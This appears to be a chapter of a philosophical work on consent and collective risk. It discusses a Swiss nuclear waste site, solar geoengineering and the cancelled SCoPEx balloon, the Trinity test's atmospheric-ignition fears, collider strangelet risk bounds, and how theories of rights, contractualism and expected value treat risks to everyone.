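Van de Poel and Taebi both recommend "wide" reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed from Rawls's work. Taebi divides it into three levels. The lowest is people's considered judgements about particular cases, and surveys and votes are evidence of these. The middle level is principles for deciding cases, and the highest is moral theories, such as theories of justice. Any of the three may have to be revised to fit the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the final beliefs must be consistent, and some must also support or explain others.

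Taebi sketches how this might work for multinational repositories. The Wellenberg makes a better illustration because we know how people voted.

A vote on a repository should include everyone significantly exposed to its risks, whether or not they live in the host village. The simpler principle that a repository is acceptable if the host village votes for it fits the village's 63 per cent vote in favour but conflicts with the canton's refusal. Even if the canton's voters knew little about geology, under theories of fair procedure anyone who bears a significant risk should have a say, and Nidwalden is so small that many of its people live near the mountain.

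Theories of distributive justice support the principle that people who bear a burden for the country deserve compensation, but the survey seems to count against it. If the residents objected to being bought, and not to being compensated, the principle can be kept but applied differently. The authorities would settle whether the site is safe and needed before anyone mentioned money, and would then pay for things the whole community uses. The 1994 vote fits this version better than the survey does.

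Later generations can't answer surveys, so the judgement here has to depend mostly on the top level. If justice requires protecting them, a village on leaky rock is not an acceptable site, however large the majority that votes for it. This changes the first principle again, limiting a vote to deciding between sites that are safe enough for people in the distant future.

Taebi adds a test of fairness in which people in every affected place say whether they would accept the terms if the waste were coming to them. If a Zurich resident likes cheap nuclear power but would reject the Wellenberg terms for her own suburb, she has reason to doubt that they are fair to Nidwalden.

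This gives a better rule than "the village said yes", but the result depends on choices that the method leaves open. Someone who trusts geologists more than voters could discount the canton's refusal, adjust everything else to match, and reach an equally coherent equilibrium. Taebi grants that there may be no consensus, and thinks the exercise is then useful for showing where people disagree. He also thinks that, other things being equal, the most defensible ethical analysis is one that the people exposed to the risk support. Most voters in Nidwalden did not support the repository. A philosopher who had brought all three levels into full agreement in favour of it would have had a good argument to offer them before the next vote, but would still not have had their permission to build it.

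## Cooling the planet with aerosols: when everyone is affected and anyone could refuse

Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the whole planet at once, so nobody could refuse it the way a town can refuse a nuclear waste site, leaving the developer to look for another town. Aircraft would fly about 20 kilometres up and release a sulphur gas, which would turn into tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world was about half a degree Celsius cooler for a year or so. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, reports that the injections could start to lower temperatures within months. They would cost far less than replacing fossil fuels, which will take trillions of dollars a year, but they would not undo climate change. Clark (2023) notes that their effects might differ between regions and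 that they would do nothing about ocean acidification.

The gravest dangers are tail risks. Aerosols that cool the planet also change rainfall, and Lazard reports that models disagree about whether some regions would get more rain or less. If the Asian monsoon failed for several years, hundreds of millions of people could lose their harvests. Stopping is dangerous too. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as people wanted the cooling, which could be a century or more. Wong (2014) warned in *Maintenance Required* that ethicists could easily overlook this upkeep. If a war grounded the aircraft, other countries would have some months to replace them. If nobody did, and the aerosols had been offsetting a full degree of warming, most of that warming would return within a decade or two, several times faster than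 the world is warming now.

### The balloon that never flew

Harvard researchers planned a small test of the idea, called SCoPEx, which would have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measured how it behaved. The first flight, planned for June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any dust. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people in four countries, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking Harvard to cancel it. They objected that nobody had consulted the Saami, and warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and weaken efforts to cut emissions. The project's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

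It isn't obvious what the Saami would have been consenting to. A balloon carrying instruments puts a reindeer herder in very little danger, so she had hardly any claim to waive. The Council mainly objected to where the research might lead, and other people are exposed to that too. *Consenting to Geoengineering* (Wong 2016) describes one reason to count such objections at the research stage: research can gather momentum and make deployment more likely. If so, people everywhere had a stake in the flight, and Harvard could not have asked them all.

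The complaint about consultation is stronger. Wong quotes the Oxford Principles, a proposed set of rules for geoengineering, under which researchers should wherever possible "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of" the people affected. Harvard could easily have told the Saami about the flight and heard their views, whether or not they had a right to stop it.

Others have since pressed ahead. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the planet, including small outdoor experiments. That October Stardust Solutions, which is developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million from investors. Florida, however, made it a crime in 2025 to release substances into the air to change the weather or the sunlight. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*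 (2026) describes a summit in Reykjavik in October 2026, where more than 250 people from six continents discussed intervening in the climate. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which urged governments to stop funding such research.

None of this amounts to deployment. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, writes that the world has not decided whether to use the technology. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. But a coalition of respectable governments would face the same problem of consent as a rogue billionaire, because most of the people under the aerosols would live outside the coalition's countries.

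### From one patient to eight billion people

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, informed consent in medicine gives a single non-expert a veto, even when many expert physicians disagree. This is tolerable because a patient who refuses an operation mostly affects herself. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks the veto stops making sense once many people share a risk. If two neighbours each need the other's consent, he writes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the first can forbid the second to drive through town, and the second can forbid the first to heat his house with coal.

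In 2006 Hansson argued more generally that informed consent does not transfer from the clinic to collective projects. Developers often can't tell exactly who will be affected, and they can't realistically give each of those people a veto. He also objected that people are asked to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should have helped work out the alternatives. He thought consent could still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, accept this division for the risks of nanomaterials and study consent only among workers and consumers. The same division applies to aerosols, because a mechanic can refuse a job that involves handling sulphur, while a farmer below the flight path has no way to refuse exposure.

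The veto quickly becomes unworkable as the number of people grows. Suppose each person, independently of the others, has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing to a project. The chance that *n* people all agree is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for a hundred people, 37 per cent for a thousand and 0.0045 per cent for ten thousand. If the project needed the consent of 8 billion people, about 8 million would refuse. For an even chance that nobody refuses, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about 1 in 11.5 billion.

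People in a village listen to the same leaders and live through the same droughts, so they may agree or refuse as a block instead of deciding independently. This makes unanimity more likely than the formula implies. It could make unanimous consent achievable in a village of a thousand, but it won't in the whole world, where millions of people oppose almost any proposal.

If governments dropped the veto but still informed and asked everybody, and went ahead if enough people agreed, it would be misleading to call the procedure consent. A patient's refusal determines whether a surgeon may operate on her, but a woman who refused the aerosols would get exactly the same ones as a woman who agreed. The procedure might still be an excellent way to make a decision.

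### What is left of consent without the veto

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, sets aside the number of people involved and looks for other differences between medicine and technology. A patient who sees a doctor already wants to get better, so they need not discuss whether health is a good aim. With a new technology, people often dispute the aim itself. Asveld quotes opponents of new mobile phone masts who called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". She also argues that doctors test treatments under controlled conditions, so the size of a risk is fairly well settled before the patient decides, whereas estimates of a technology's risks rest on debatable assumptions about how people will use it and what might go wrong.

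She concludes that technology needs more debate than medicine does, including debate about aims, but that an individual's answer should not be binding. Her call for more debate fits SCoPEx very well. A consent form given to the Saami would have covered the danger from the balloon flight, but they wanted to discuss whether anybody should be preparing to dim the sun.

Her argument for the second half is weaker. She says that ordinary people are authorities on whether a risk is worth taking, but not on how large it is, and that for technologies these questions are hard to separate. But if experts' estimates depend partly on value judgements, the experts have less authority too. She sets aside a better reason not to make one person's answer binding, which is that it would bind everybody else.

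Aerosols do support her point about estimates. Gruener (2026) says in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of research nobody knows whether the world could ever use the technology responsibly. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, which she was introducing, divides the work into stages that would cost between $370 million and about $1.4 billion before any deliberate cooling began. Reflective estimates that small outdoor experiments would reduce uncertainty about the aerosols' cooling effect by about 25 per cent, and that a later stage, tracking aerosols around the globe, would reduce it by about 66 per cent. In the final stage, researchers would watch the real cooling for unexpected effects, so, as with pig organs, people would have to take the risk to learn how large it is.

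The philosopher Jukka Varelius replied to the objection about vetoes. He thinks vetoes have some uses in collective decisions, but where they don't fit, a person's power over the decision should depend on how much she has at stake. For example, a landowner has no veto over the use of her land if it means nothing to her and other people need it to survive. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a similar voting rule, which weights each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects her interests compared with other people's.

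Weighting votes by what people have at stake seems fairer than giving a subsistence farmer and a banker in an air-conditioned office the same say over the monsoon. But whoever measured the stakes could largely determine the result, and many people on opposite sides would have their lives at stake. The farmer may lose however heavily we weight her vote, and if she does, she has not waived her claim against the people who release the aerosols. Varelius keeps the idea that the people with the most to lose should have the most control, but he offers no substitute for the permission of those who are outvoted.

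Wong instead distinguishes three models of consent. Explicit consent is the kind patients give before treatment. Obtaining it would be difficult in practice, and he doubts that it can be voluntary when nobody can opt out. People in later centuries cannot give it at all. Implied consent, as he uses the term, is inferred from other choices, so if people tolerate a technology about as risky as aerosols, we may infer that they would accept aerosols too. Wong objects that this requires an objective scale for comparing the two risks, that people may use different standards in different parts of life, and that it leaves the decision to whichever experts draw the inference. His objections are convincing, because someone who accepts the risk of driving to work every day has not agreed to the risk of disrupting the monsoon.

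Hypothetical consent is the easiest kind to apply, since it doesn't require asking anyone. But Wong points out that if its moral force comes from the fairness of the imagined conditions, we could appeal to fairness directly and leave consent out. He also doubts that people with very different ideas of a good life would all accept the same imagined conditions.

Wong argues that the choice among the models depends on a person's ideal of democracy, and he does not pick one himself. Someone who thinks decisions are legitimate only when everyone affected takes part will want explicit consent, while someone who trusts elected representatives may accept hypothetical consent to the institutions. He says one could either defend an ideal of democracy before choosing a model or fit the model to each case and to the political beliefs of the people affected.

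This explains why people who all say they favour consent can disagree about SCoPEx. But Wong separates the legitimacy of a decision from the moral justification for putting particular people at risk, and mainly discusses legitimacy. A legitimate parliament could still wrong a farmer by putting her harvest at risk, and her objection doesn't depend on any ideal of democracy.

### When refusing is dangerous too

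Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* cites a United Nations forecast that warming could peak at 2.2 to 3.6 °C this century. Suppose a farmer in India fears that aerosols will weaken the monsoon, while a roofer in Pakistan fears that the heat will kill him without them. If the farmer can veto the aerosols, the roofer faces a risk he never agreed to. If the roofer can likewise refuse the heat, neither using the aerosols nor doing without them is permissible. Steel found the same contradiction in a universal right to refuse, and Hansson makes the point about risks in general.

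A veto over aerosols alone avoids the contradiction by treating the status quo as the default. The best defence of this is that spraying aerosols would endanger the farmer, whereas not spraying only leaves the roofer alone, and he has no claim that anyone should cool the planet for him. But other people caused much of the heat without asking him. A factory owner who has poisoned his neighbour's well is not just leaving her alone when he refuses to clean it. The roofer has a strong claim against the countries that emitted most, but it is less clear that those countries may meet it by endangering the farmer, since they could also cut their emissions faster or pay for shelter from the heat.

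The status quo also changes. Once aircraft have been releasing aerosols for thirty years, continuing is the default, and stopping would expose billions of people to rapid warming. A rule that nobody may change course without everyone's consent would have let any one person block the first flights. Now it would let any one person block a slow phase-out, even if nearly everyone else wanted it.

We could avoid choosing a default by comparing each person's prospects with and without the aerosols. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* describes an individualist principle, on which it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if and only if a benefit to that same person outweighs it. If aerosols would make the farmer safer overall than unchecked warming would, this principle would allow them without her consent. But it would forbid them if they made even one person worse off on balance, however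 many lives they saved. Models give conflicting predictions about whether some regions would get wetter or drier, so nobody could rule out making someone worse off.

There are still good reasons to demand more evidence for starting than for waiting. The aerosols could have unforeseen effects, and stopping quickly would be hard. Because these reasons concern how dangerous each course is, they weaken as the warming gets worse, and they don't support giving each person a veto. Munthe (1997) goes further and denies that involuntary risks are in themselves an extra reason against a decision about technology, but he thinks a good policy for making such decisions should take involuntariness into account.

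### Who loses under each voting rule

Any rule will expose some people to a risk they did not choose, so it matters how many. Suppose that 70 per cent of people prefer the aerosols and the other 30 per cent prefer the heat.

| What it takes to approve the aerosols | Result | People who get the risk they voted against | Worst case under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No aerosols | 70%, from the heat | Nearly 100% |
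| Two-thirds majority | Aerosols | 30%, from the aerosols | Nearly 67% |
| Simple majority | Aerosols | 30%, from the aerosols | About 50% |
| Majority of representatives from equal districts | Depends on where supporters live | 30% or 70% | Nearly 75% |

The voting threshold determines how many people can be overruled in the worst case. If a proposal needs a share *q* of the votes, it can fail with just under *q* in favour or pass with 1 − *q* against. The larger of these two shares is smallest when *q* is one half. A vote by representatives can overrule more people, because aerosols could win in just over half of the districts, with just over half of the votes in each, and so pass with the support of little more than a quarter of the people.

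Requiring unanimity can therefore leave more people facing a danger they voted to avoid than any other voting rule would, even though it looks like the most protective, because it protects people only against new risks. A two-thirds rule makes sense if aerosols are probably worse than the heat for those who lose the vote, but someone has to show that they are.

Majority voting is a poor guide when a policy harms a few people much more than it helps everyone else. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Sending him in saves about nine lives in expectation, and if everyone voted for their own safety, he would lose by 10,000 to one. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse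 to send him because it would be unfair. If aerosols slightly helped billions of people and ruined the harvests of one region, the billions would outvote that region in much the same way.

Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, asks when we may treat a divided group as if it had consented. He imagines a camp of Spartan soldiers, 81 per cent of whom mildly favour a ban on lounging in the courtyard. The rest can bear army life only because of their afternoons there. Grill denies that the camp has consented, because the majority gains so little and the minority loses so much. He would accept a similar majority as enough for group consent if it gained a great deal and the minority lost almost nothing.

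He also thinks that when people vote to restrict others for their own good, those votes should count for less, or for nothing, towards the group's consent. This would apply to Europeans who voted for aerosols purely to help people in hot countries. Their concern might be real, but their votes couldn't replace the consent of a farmer in India who disagreed.

Voters also know much less than patients are supposed to. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *medical vs democratic consent* (2011) observes that they don't have to understand the issues or even know who the other candidate is, although their decisions can authorise deadly force. This is a reason to inform voters better, and another reason not to say that a majority has given informed consent for everybody.

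A world vote on aerosols is unlikely, so in practice governments would decide. Steel's argument that legitimate states can give permission for their citizens helps little, because many governments are not democratic and no state can speak for another's people. If each state had one vote, governments representing less than a tenth of the world's population could form a majority. If every state had a veto, and each of the 193 UN members independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, they would all agree about 14 per cent of the time.

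The United Nations Environment Assembly, which normally works by consensus, has come closest to trying this. Lazard notes that the Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither. The first, in 2019, would have done little more than ask for an assessment of the technology and its governance, and the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. Blocking the resolution did not stop anyone from releasing aerosols, because companies and governments do not need the Assembly's permission. A state that vetoes common rules may therefore leave its own citizens less protected than they would have been under rules it disliked.

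## The first atomic bomb test and particle colliders: risks to all that no one was asked about

The first atomic bomb test, known as Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Nobody outside the secret American project behind it had debated the test, whereas diplomats have at least debated sunlight reflection at the United Nations. Three years before the test, some of the project's physicists had worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They decided it would not, and went ahead without asking the people who would have died if they were wrong.

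### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The worry that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the air dates from a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the physicists there included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked through the problem and found such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

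The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat. Extremely hot air loses heat quickly because its electrons give off X-rays that escape through the cooler air around it. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a classified report. They called the ratio of heat lost to heat gained the safety factor. If it is above one, the reaction dies out. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse almost whenever they touch. Even then, the lowest safety factor they found was about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. To make enough air that hot, a fission bomb would have had to burn over a thousand tonnes of fuel, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

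This is reassuring, but the three physicists wrote their report in August 1946, more than a year after the test. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites Trinity as a precedent for releasing powerful AI, and writes as if the physicists already had the report, including its closing remark that further work was "highly desirable". In July 1945 they had Bethe's estimate and some wartime calculations by Konopinski, but Wiescher and Langanke note that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Compton recalled in his memoirs that in 1942 he and Oppenheimer had agreed on the need for experiments to rule out a runaway reaction. Physicists at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the 1950s and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

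Bethe told Horgan that before the test he was completely certain the bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire. Fermi took bets on whether it would, but only as a joke. Teller was a little less sure in retrospect. He wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because in July the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts.

We now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, but this doesn't settle whether the physicists were right to test it. A man who points a gun at his neighbour and pulls the trigger without checking whether it is loaded acts wrongly even if it turns out to be empty. The physicists did check carefully, but calculations can contain mistakes. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that theirs contained a serious error and, if so, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bomb would ignite the air. The risk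 they took was then one in a million, even though they had calculated it to be zero. Toby Ord and colleagues later made the general point that when a safety argument makes a disaster look almost impossible, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. By her account, he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated chance was slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and seems to be a slip.) No known calculation produced any such number, and Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. But Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*,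 points out that Compton never corrected her, though he had every reason to if she had wrongly accused him of gambling with humanity's future. Kent infers that Compton did think a risk of about three in a million was barely acceptable.

With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that living under the Nazis would be better than taking a chance on ending humanity, so he presumably thought three in a million was too small to count as a chance. Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the test, so the fear of a Nazi bomb could no longer justify whatever risk remained.

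### What the collider reviewers called safe

In 1999 newspapers asked whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, could destroy the planet. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would smash gold nuclei together at very high energies. Physicists focused most on the possibility that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter unlike ordinary nuclei. A sufficiently stable, negatively charged strangelet could pull in nearby nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth.

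Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think that no such strangelet could exist. Two groups of reviewers also argued from observation. Busza and colleagues used the fact that the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays to calculate upper bounds on the chance of disaster over the collider's planned ten years. Dar and colleagues, on a panel for the European laboratory CERN, used the rate at which stars explode. Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, multiplied such bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion.

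| Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper bounds, and the true risk could be zero. Kent agrees that it is exactly zero if current theory is correct. But both groups had at first suggested that the bounds were enough by themselves. Kent thinks anyone who relies on a bound alone must be willing to go ahead even if the risk equals the bound. He doubts the American government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

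The reviewers also misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that running the collider for 500 million years would be safe. At a risk of 1 in 50 million per decade, that run would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues described a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this description after Kent criticised it, and said they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no effort to seek authorisation again.

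Even the Moon's survival is weaker evidence than it sounds. Busza and colleagues set their bounds at the level of risk at which cosmic rays would, on average, have made one dangerous strangelet on the Moon by now. The Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving at that level. A bound with 95 per cent confidence would have to be three times as high.

Kent proposed comparing the bounds with existing safety rules. British guidance on nuclear waste treated a yearly risk above one in a million as too high for certain accidents that might kill about five people. That limit works out to 0.000005 expected deaths a year. With 6 billion lives at stake, keeping expected deaths that low requires a yearly risk of about 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. Kent also estimated that 10¹⁷ people might live in the Earth's remaining billion years. Counting them too would lower the limit to about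 10⁻²².

Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven considered a more generous standard, under which a new risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which is perhaps one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. He is right, but his example is persuasive partly because the industry actually kills people. The collider would almost certainly kill no one, and that difference may matter morally.

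It also affects Kent's calculation. The CERN panel's leader, Alvaro de Rújula, called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. Kent defends the multiplication by assuming that a disaster that kills many people at once is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. But a government might refuse to kill 120 people for the sake of physics because those particular people would be certain to die, not because 120 expected deaths are too many. Governments already accept expected deaths when they build motorways.

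Regardless of this calculation, Kent objected that laboratories were letting the "personal risk criteria" of the scientists they chose to consult determine how much danger everyone else should face. Physicists can say whether a strangelet is likely to exist, but they have no special authority on how much risk a baker in Peru should run so that they can learn about gold nuclei. The physicists also wanted the experiment to go ahead. Kent recommended that societies agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a particular experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it. The public could realistically consent to a general limit, since it is easier to debate than the physics of strangelets, but Americans could not consent on behalf of people in other countries.

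### Eight thousand deaths or a small chance of eight billion

Two imaginary experiments each expose all 8 billion people alive today to a one-in-a-million risk of death. In the first, the risks are independent, so one person's death doesn't affect anyone else's chances. In the second, either everyone dies or no one does.

| | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
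| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Probable number of deaths | 7,700 to 8,300 | 0 |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1 in a million |

As with the two chemical plants in the imaginary town, we can't use people's consent to their own risk to decide which experiment to run, but here the whole species is at stake.

Concern for themselves and for their families and friends could lead people to choose the experiment that might end humanity over one that exposes each person to a separate risk. If the risks are separate, a woman with fifty people close to her has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing one of them. A shared risk would never leave her mourning anyone, because everyone would die together. The objection to that experiment must therefore rest on something else, such as the loss of all later generations and of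 everything people have made.

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that a preference for avoiding catastrophes can conflict with a preference for sharing risks fairly. Suppose we must choose between letting Ann die for certain and giving Ann and Ben independent 50 per cent risks of death. Either way, we expect one death. Sharing the risk is fairer to Ann, but it creates a 25 per cent chance that both die.

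The same thing happens with smaller differences. If Ann's risk is *p* + *e* and Ben's is *p* − *e*, giving each of them a risk of *p* raises the chance that both die by *e*², and raises the chance that neither does by the same amount. Let *u*(*n*) be the value of an outcome in which *n* people die. Preferring the equal risks then means that

*u*(0) + *u*(2) > 2*u*(1),

so a second death must matter less than the first. Someone who is especially concerned to avoid catastrophes thinks the second death matters more. Nobody can consistently hold both views if the value of an outcome depends only on how many people die.

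Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent. If we toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben dies, each has a 50 per cent chance of dying, but they can't both die. We could do the same for the whole world by choosing 8,000 victims by lot, which gives everybody an equal one-in-a-million risk and rules out extinction. Yet most people who would allow the collider would be horrified by a lottery that killed 8,000 people for the same discoveries, so fairness and avoiding catastrophe can't be the only things that matter.

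### Risking lives without asking

Nobody could get 8 billion people to consent to either experiment, since a single refusal would stop it. But not every risk to the whole world can require consent. Häggström points out that even crossing a street might start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He puts the chance above 10⁻³⁰, yet people cross streets without the world's consent. The question is whether a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody could also be acceptable, and if so, why.

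If only expected value matters, the shared risk is acceptable when the expected benefits are worth more than 8,000 lives and no safer way of getting them would be better overall. Häggström makes the same calculation and gives it serious weight, but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can produce strange results. If we count the 10¹⁶ people who might one day live on Earth, the expected loss rises from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. The expected benefits may rise too. Kent admits basic physics has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a vast number of future lives, and nobody knows whether that chance is larger or smaller than the risk.

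In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. The obvious objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a stranger who wanted your wallet could threaten a disaster so large that even a minute chance he was telling the truth would seem to justify paying him. Price answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. This works fairly well for Trinity, where Bethe and Teller understood the physics better than almost anyone, but less well when the experts who understand a risk also want to take it.

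Rights theorists start with the people at risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it is no longer a violation itself, and found no principled place to draw the line. A right against every risk would forbid cooking on a gas stove, to use Judith Jarvis Thomson's example, because the stove has a very small chance of blowing up the neighbours. Any looser limit on each person's risk that still forbade the experiment would also forbid a good deal of driving.

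Nozick also considered allowing some risky acts if the people responsible compensate anyone they harm. If separate accidents killed 8,000 people, the laboratory could pay their families. If a single disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so a promise of compensation would cost the laboratory nothing and would not protect anyone.

The laboratory could pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At $10 each, slightly less than the value American regulators would put on a one-in-a-million risk of death, this would come to $80 billion, several times what any collider has cost. Even then it would be a forced sale, because people who wanted $1,000, or who would not sell at any price, would have no say. Nozick thought it unfair for the person who crosses another's boundary to set the price and keep all the gains from the exchange. He also argued that some acts should be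 forbidden because people would live in fear of them even if they knew they would be compensated. Trinity caused no such fear only because it was secret, and keeping people ignorant of a danger can't make it permissible to expose them to it.

Thomson doubted that people have a right not to be put at risk in addition to their right not to be harmed. If she was right, experimenters who put people at risk wrong nobody as long as no harm results. Yet the man with the unchecked gun seems to wrong his neighbour even if the neighbour is unharmed, although we could say that he acted badly without violating his neighbour's rights.

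Hansson suggested treating risks as part of an exchange. As van de Poel quotes him, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only within "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". I may endanger you by driving because you may do the same to me, and we are both better off with cars. This is the most promising explanation of why nobody needs permission from others to put them at risk by driving, but it works because one driver can kill only a few people. If each of the 193 member states of the United Nations ran one experiment a year with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 1.9 per cent. A fair system would have to ration such experiments and give every country a say in who could run them and a share of the benefits. Trinity certainly didn't meet these conditions. The people of Hiroshima shared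 the risk of the test but not its benefits, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on them three weeks later.

Contractualists compare individual people's complaints without adding them together, so it matters whether they judge the complaints before the event or after it. James Lenman and Johann Frick both defend judging them beforehand. Frick argues, for example, that vaccinating every child can be justified to each of them if it is in each child's interests in advance, even when a few will almost certainly die. Before the experiment, each person's complaint is about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a benefit that outweighs this risk for each person could justify it. But because complaints aren't added together, endangering 8 billion people is no harder to justify than endangering one. It also makes no difference whether people face separate risks or share a single one. Frick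 does not think contractualism is the whole of morality, so he could object to the risk of extinction on other grounds.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that a person's complaint about being harmed is no weaker because the harm was unlikely. With separate risks, thousands of people will almost certainly have the gravest possible complaint. With the shared risk, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anybody will. If we discount for that chance, the shared risk looks far easier to justify than the 8,000 deaths, though someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes would say the opposite. If we don't discount for it, both experiments are wrong, but so is air travel. Scanlon avoids this problem by using probability to decide how much care people must take. This is a sensible standard for drivers and pilots. For an experiment that might kill everyone, it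 requires physicists to do every useful calculation and measurement first, but doesn't specify how much is enough.

### Deciding when the theories disagree

A government deciding about the experiment might reasonably be unsure which of these theories is right. Van de Poel considers the proposal that it choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. The government would decide how confident it was in each theory, score every option by how strongly each theory supported it, and average each option's scores, using its confidence in the theories as weights.

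Suppose the experiment is expected to save 10,000 lives and cause 8,000 deaths, and the government is 60 per cent confident in expected value and 40 per cent confident in a theory of rights under which the experiment is wrong. The net gain of 2,000 lives adds 0.6 × 2,000 = 1,200 to the average. Violating those rights would cancel this out if it were as bad as losing 3,000 lives, because 0.4 × 3,000 is also 1,200, so the government should cancel the experiment if the violation is worse than that. But neither theory includes an exchange rate between rights and lives, so the government would have to make one up, and its decision would depend on the number it chose.

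Van de Poel's main objection is that this method gives the government no reasons it could offer to the people it endangers. It could tell them that the weighted average favoured taking the risk, but not why they should have to bear it. One might reply that we accept election results without requiring voters to agree on their reasons. Van de Poel answers that elections have a democratic authority that a calculation lacks. His answer is especially strong here, because people who had no vote on the experiment are at least owed an explanation.

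Other methods have problems too. A government could follow the theory it thinks most likely, but then it might run the experiment because it was 51 per cent confident in one theory, while thinking there was a 49 per cent chance that it was doing something terrible. It could instead choose the option with the best worst-case score across all the theories, but then its choice could depend on a theory it hardly believes. When van de Poel applied six rules to a made-up choice about a pandemic lockdown, two led to a full lockdown, two to a partial one and one to no lockdown. The sixth produced a tie between a full lockdown and none.

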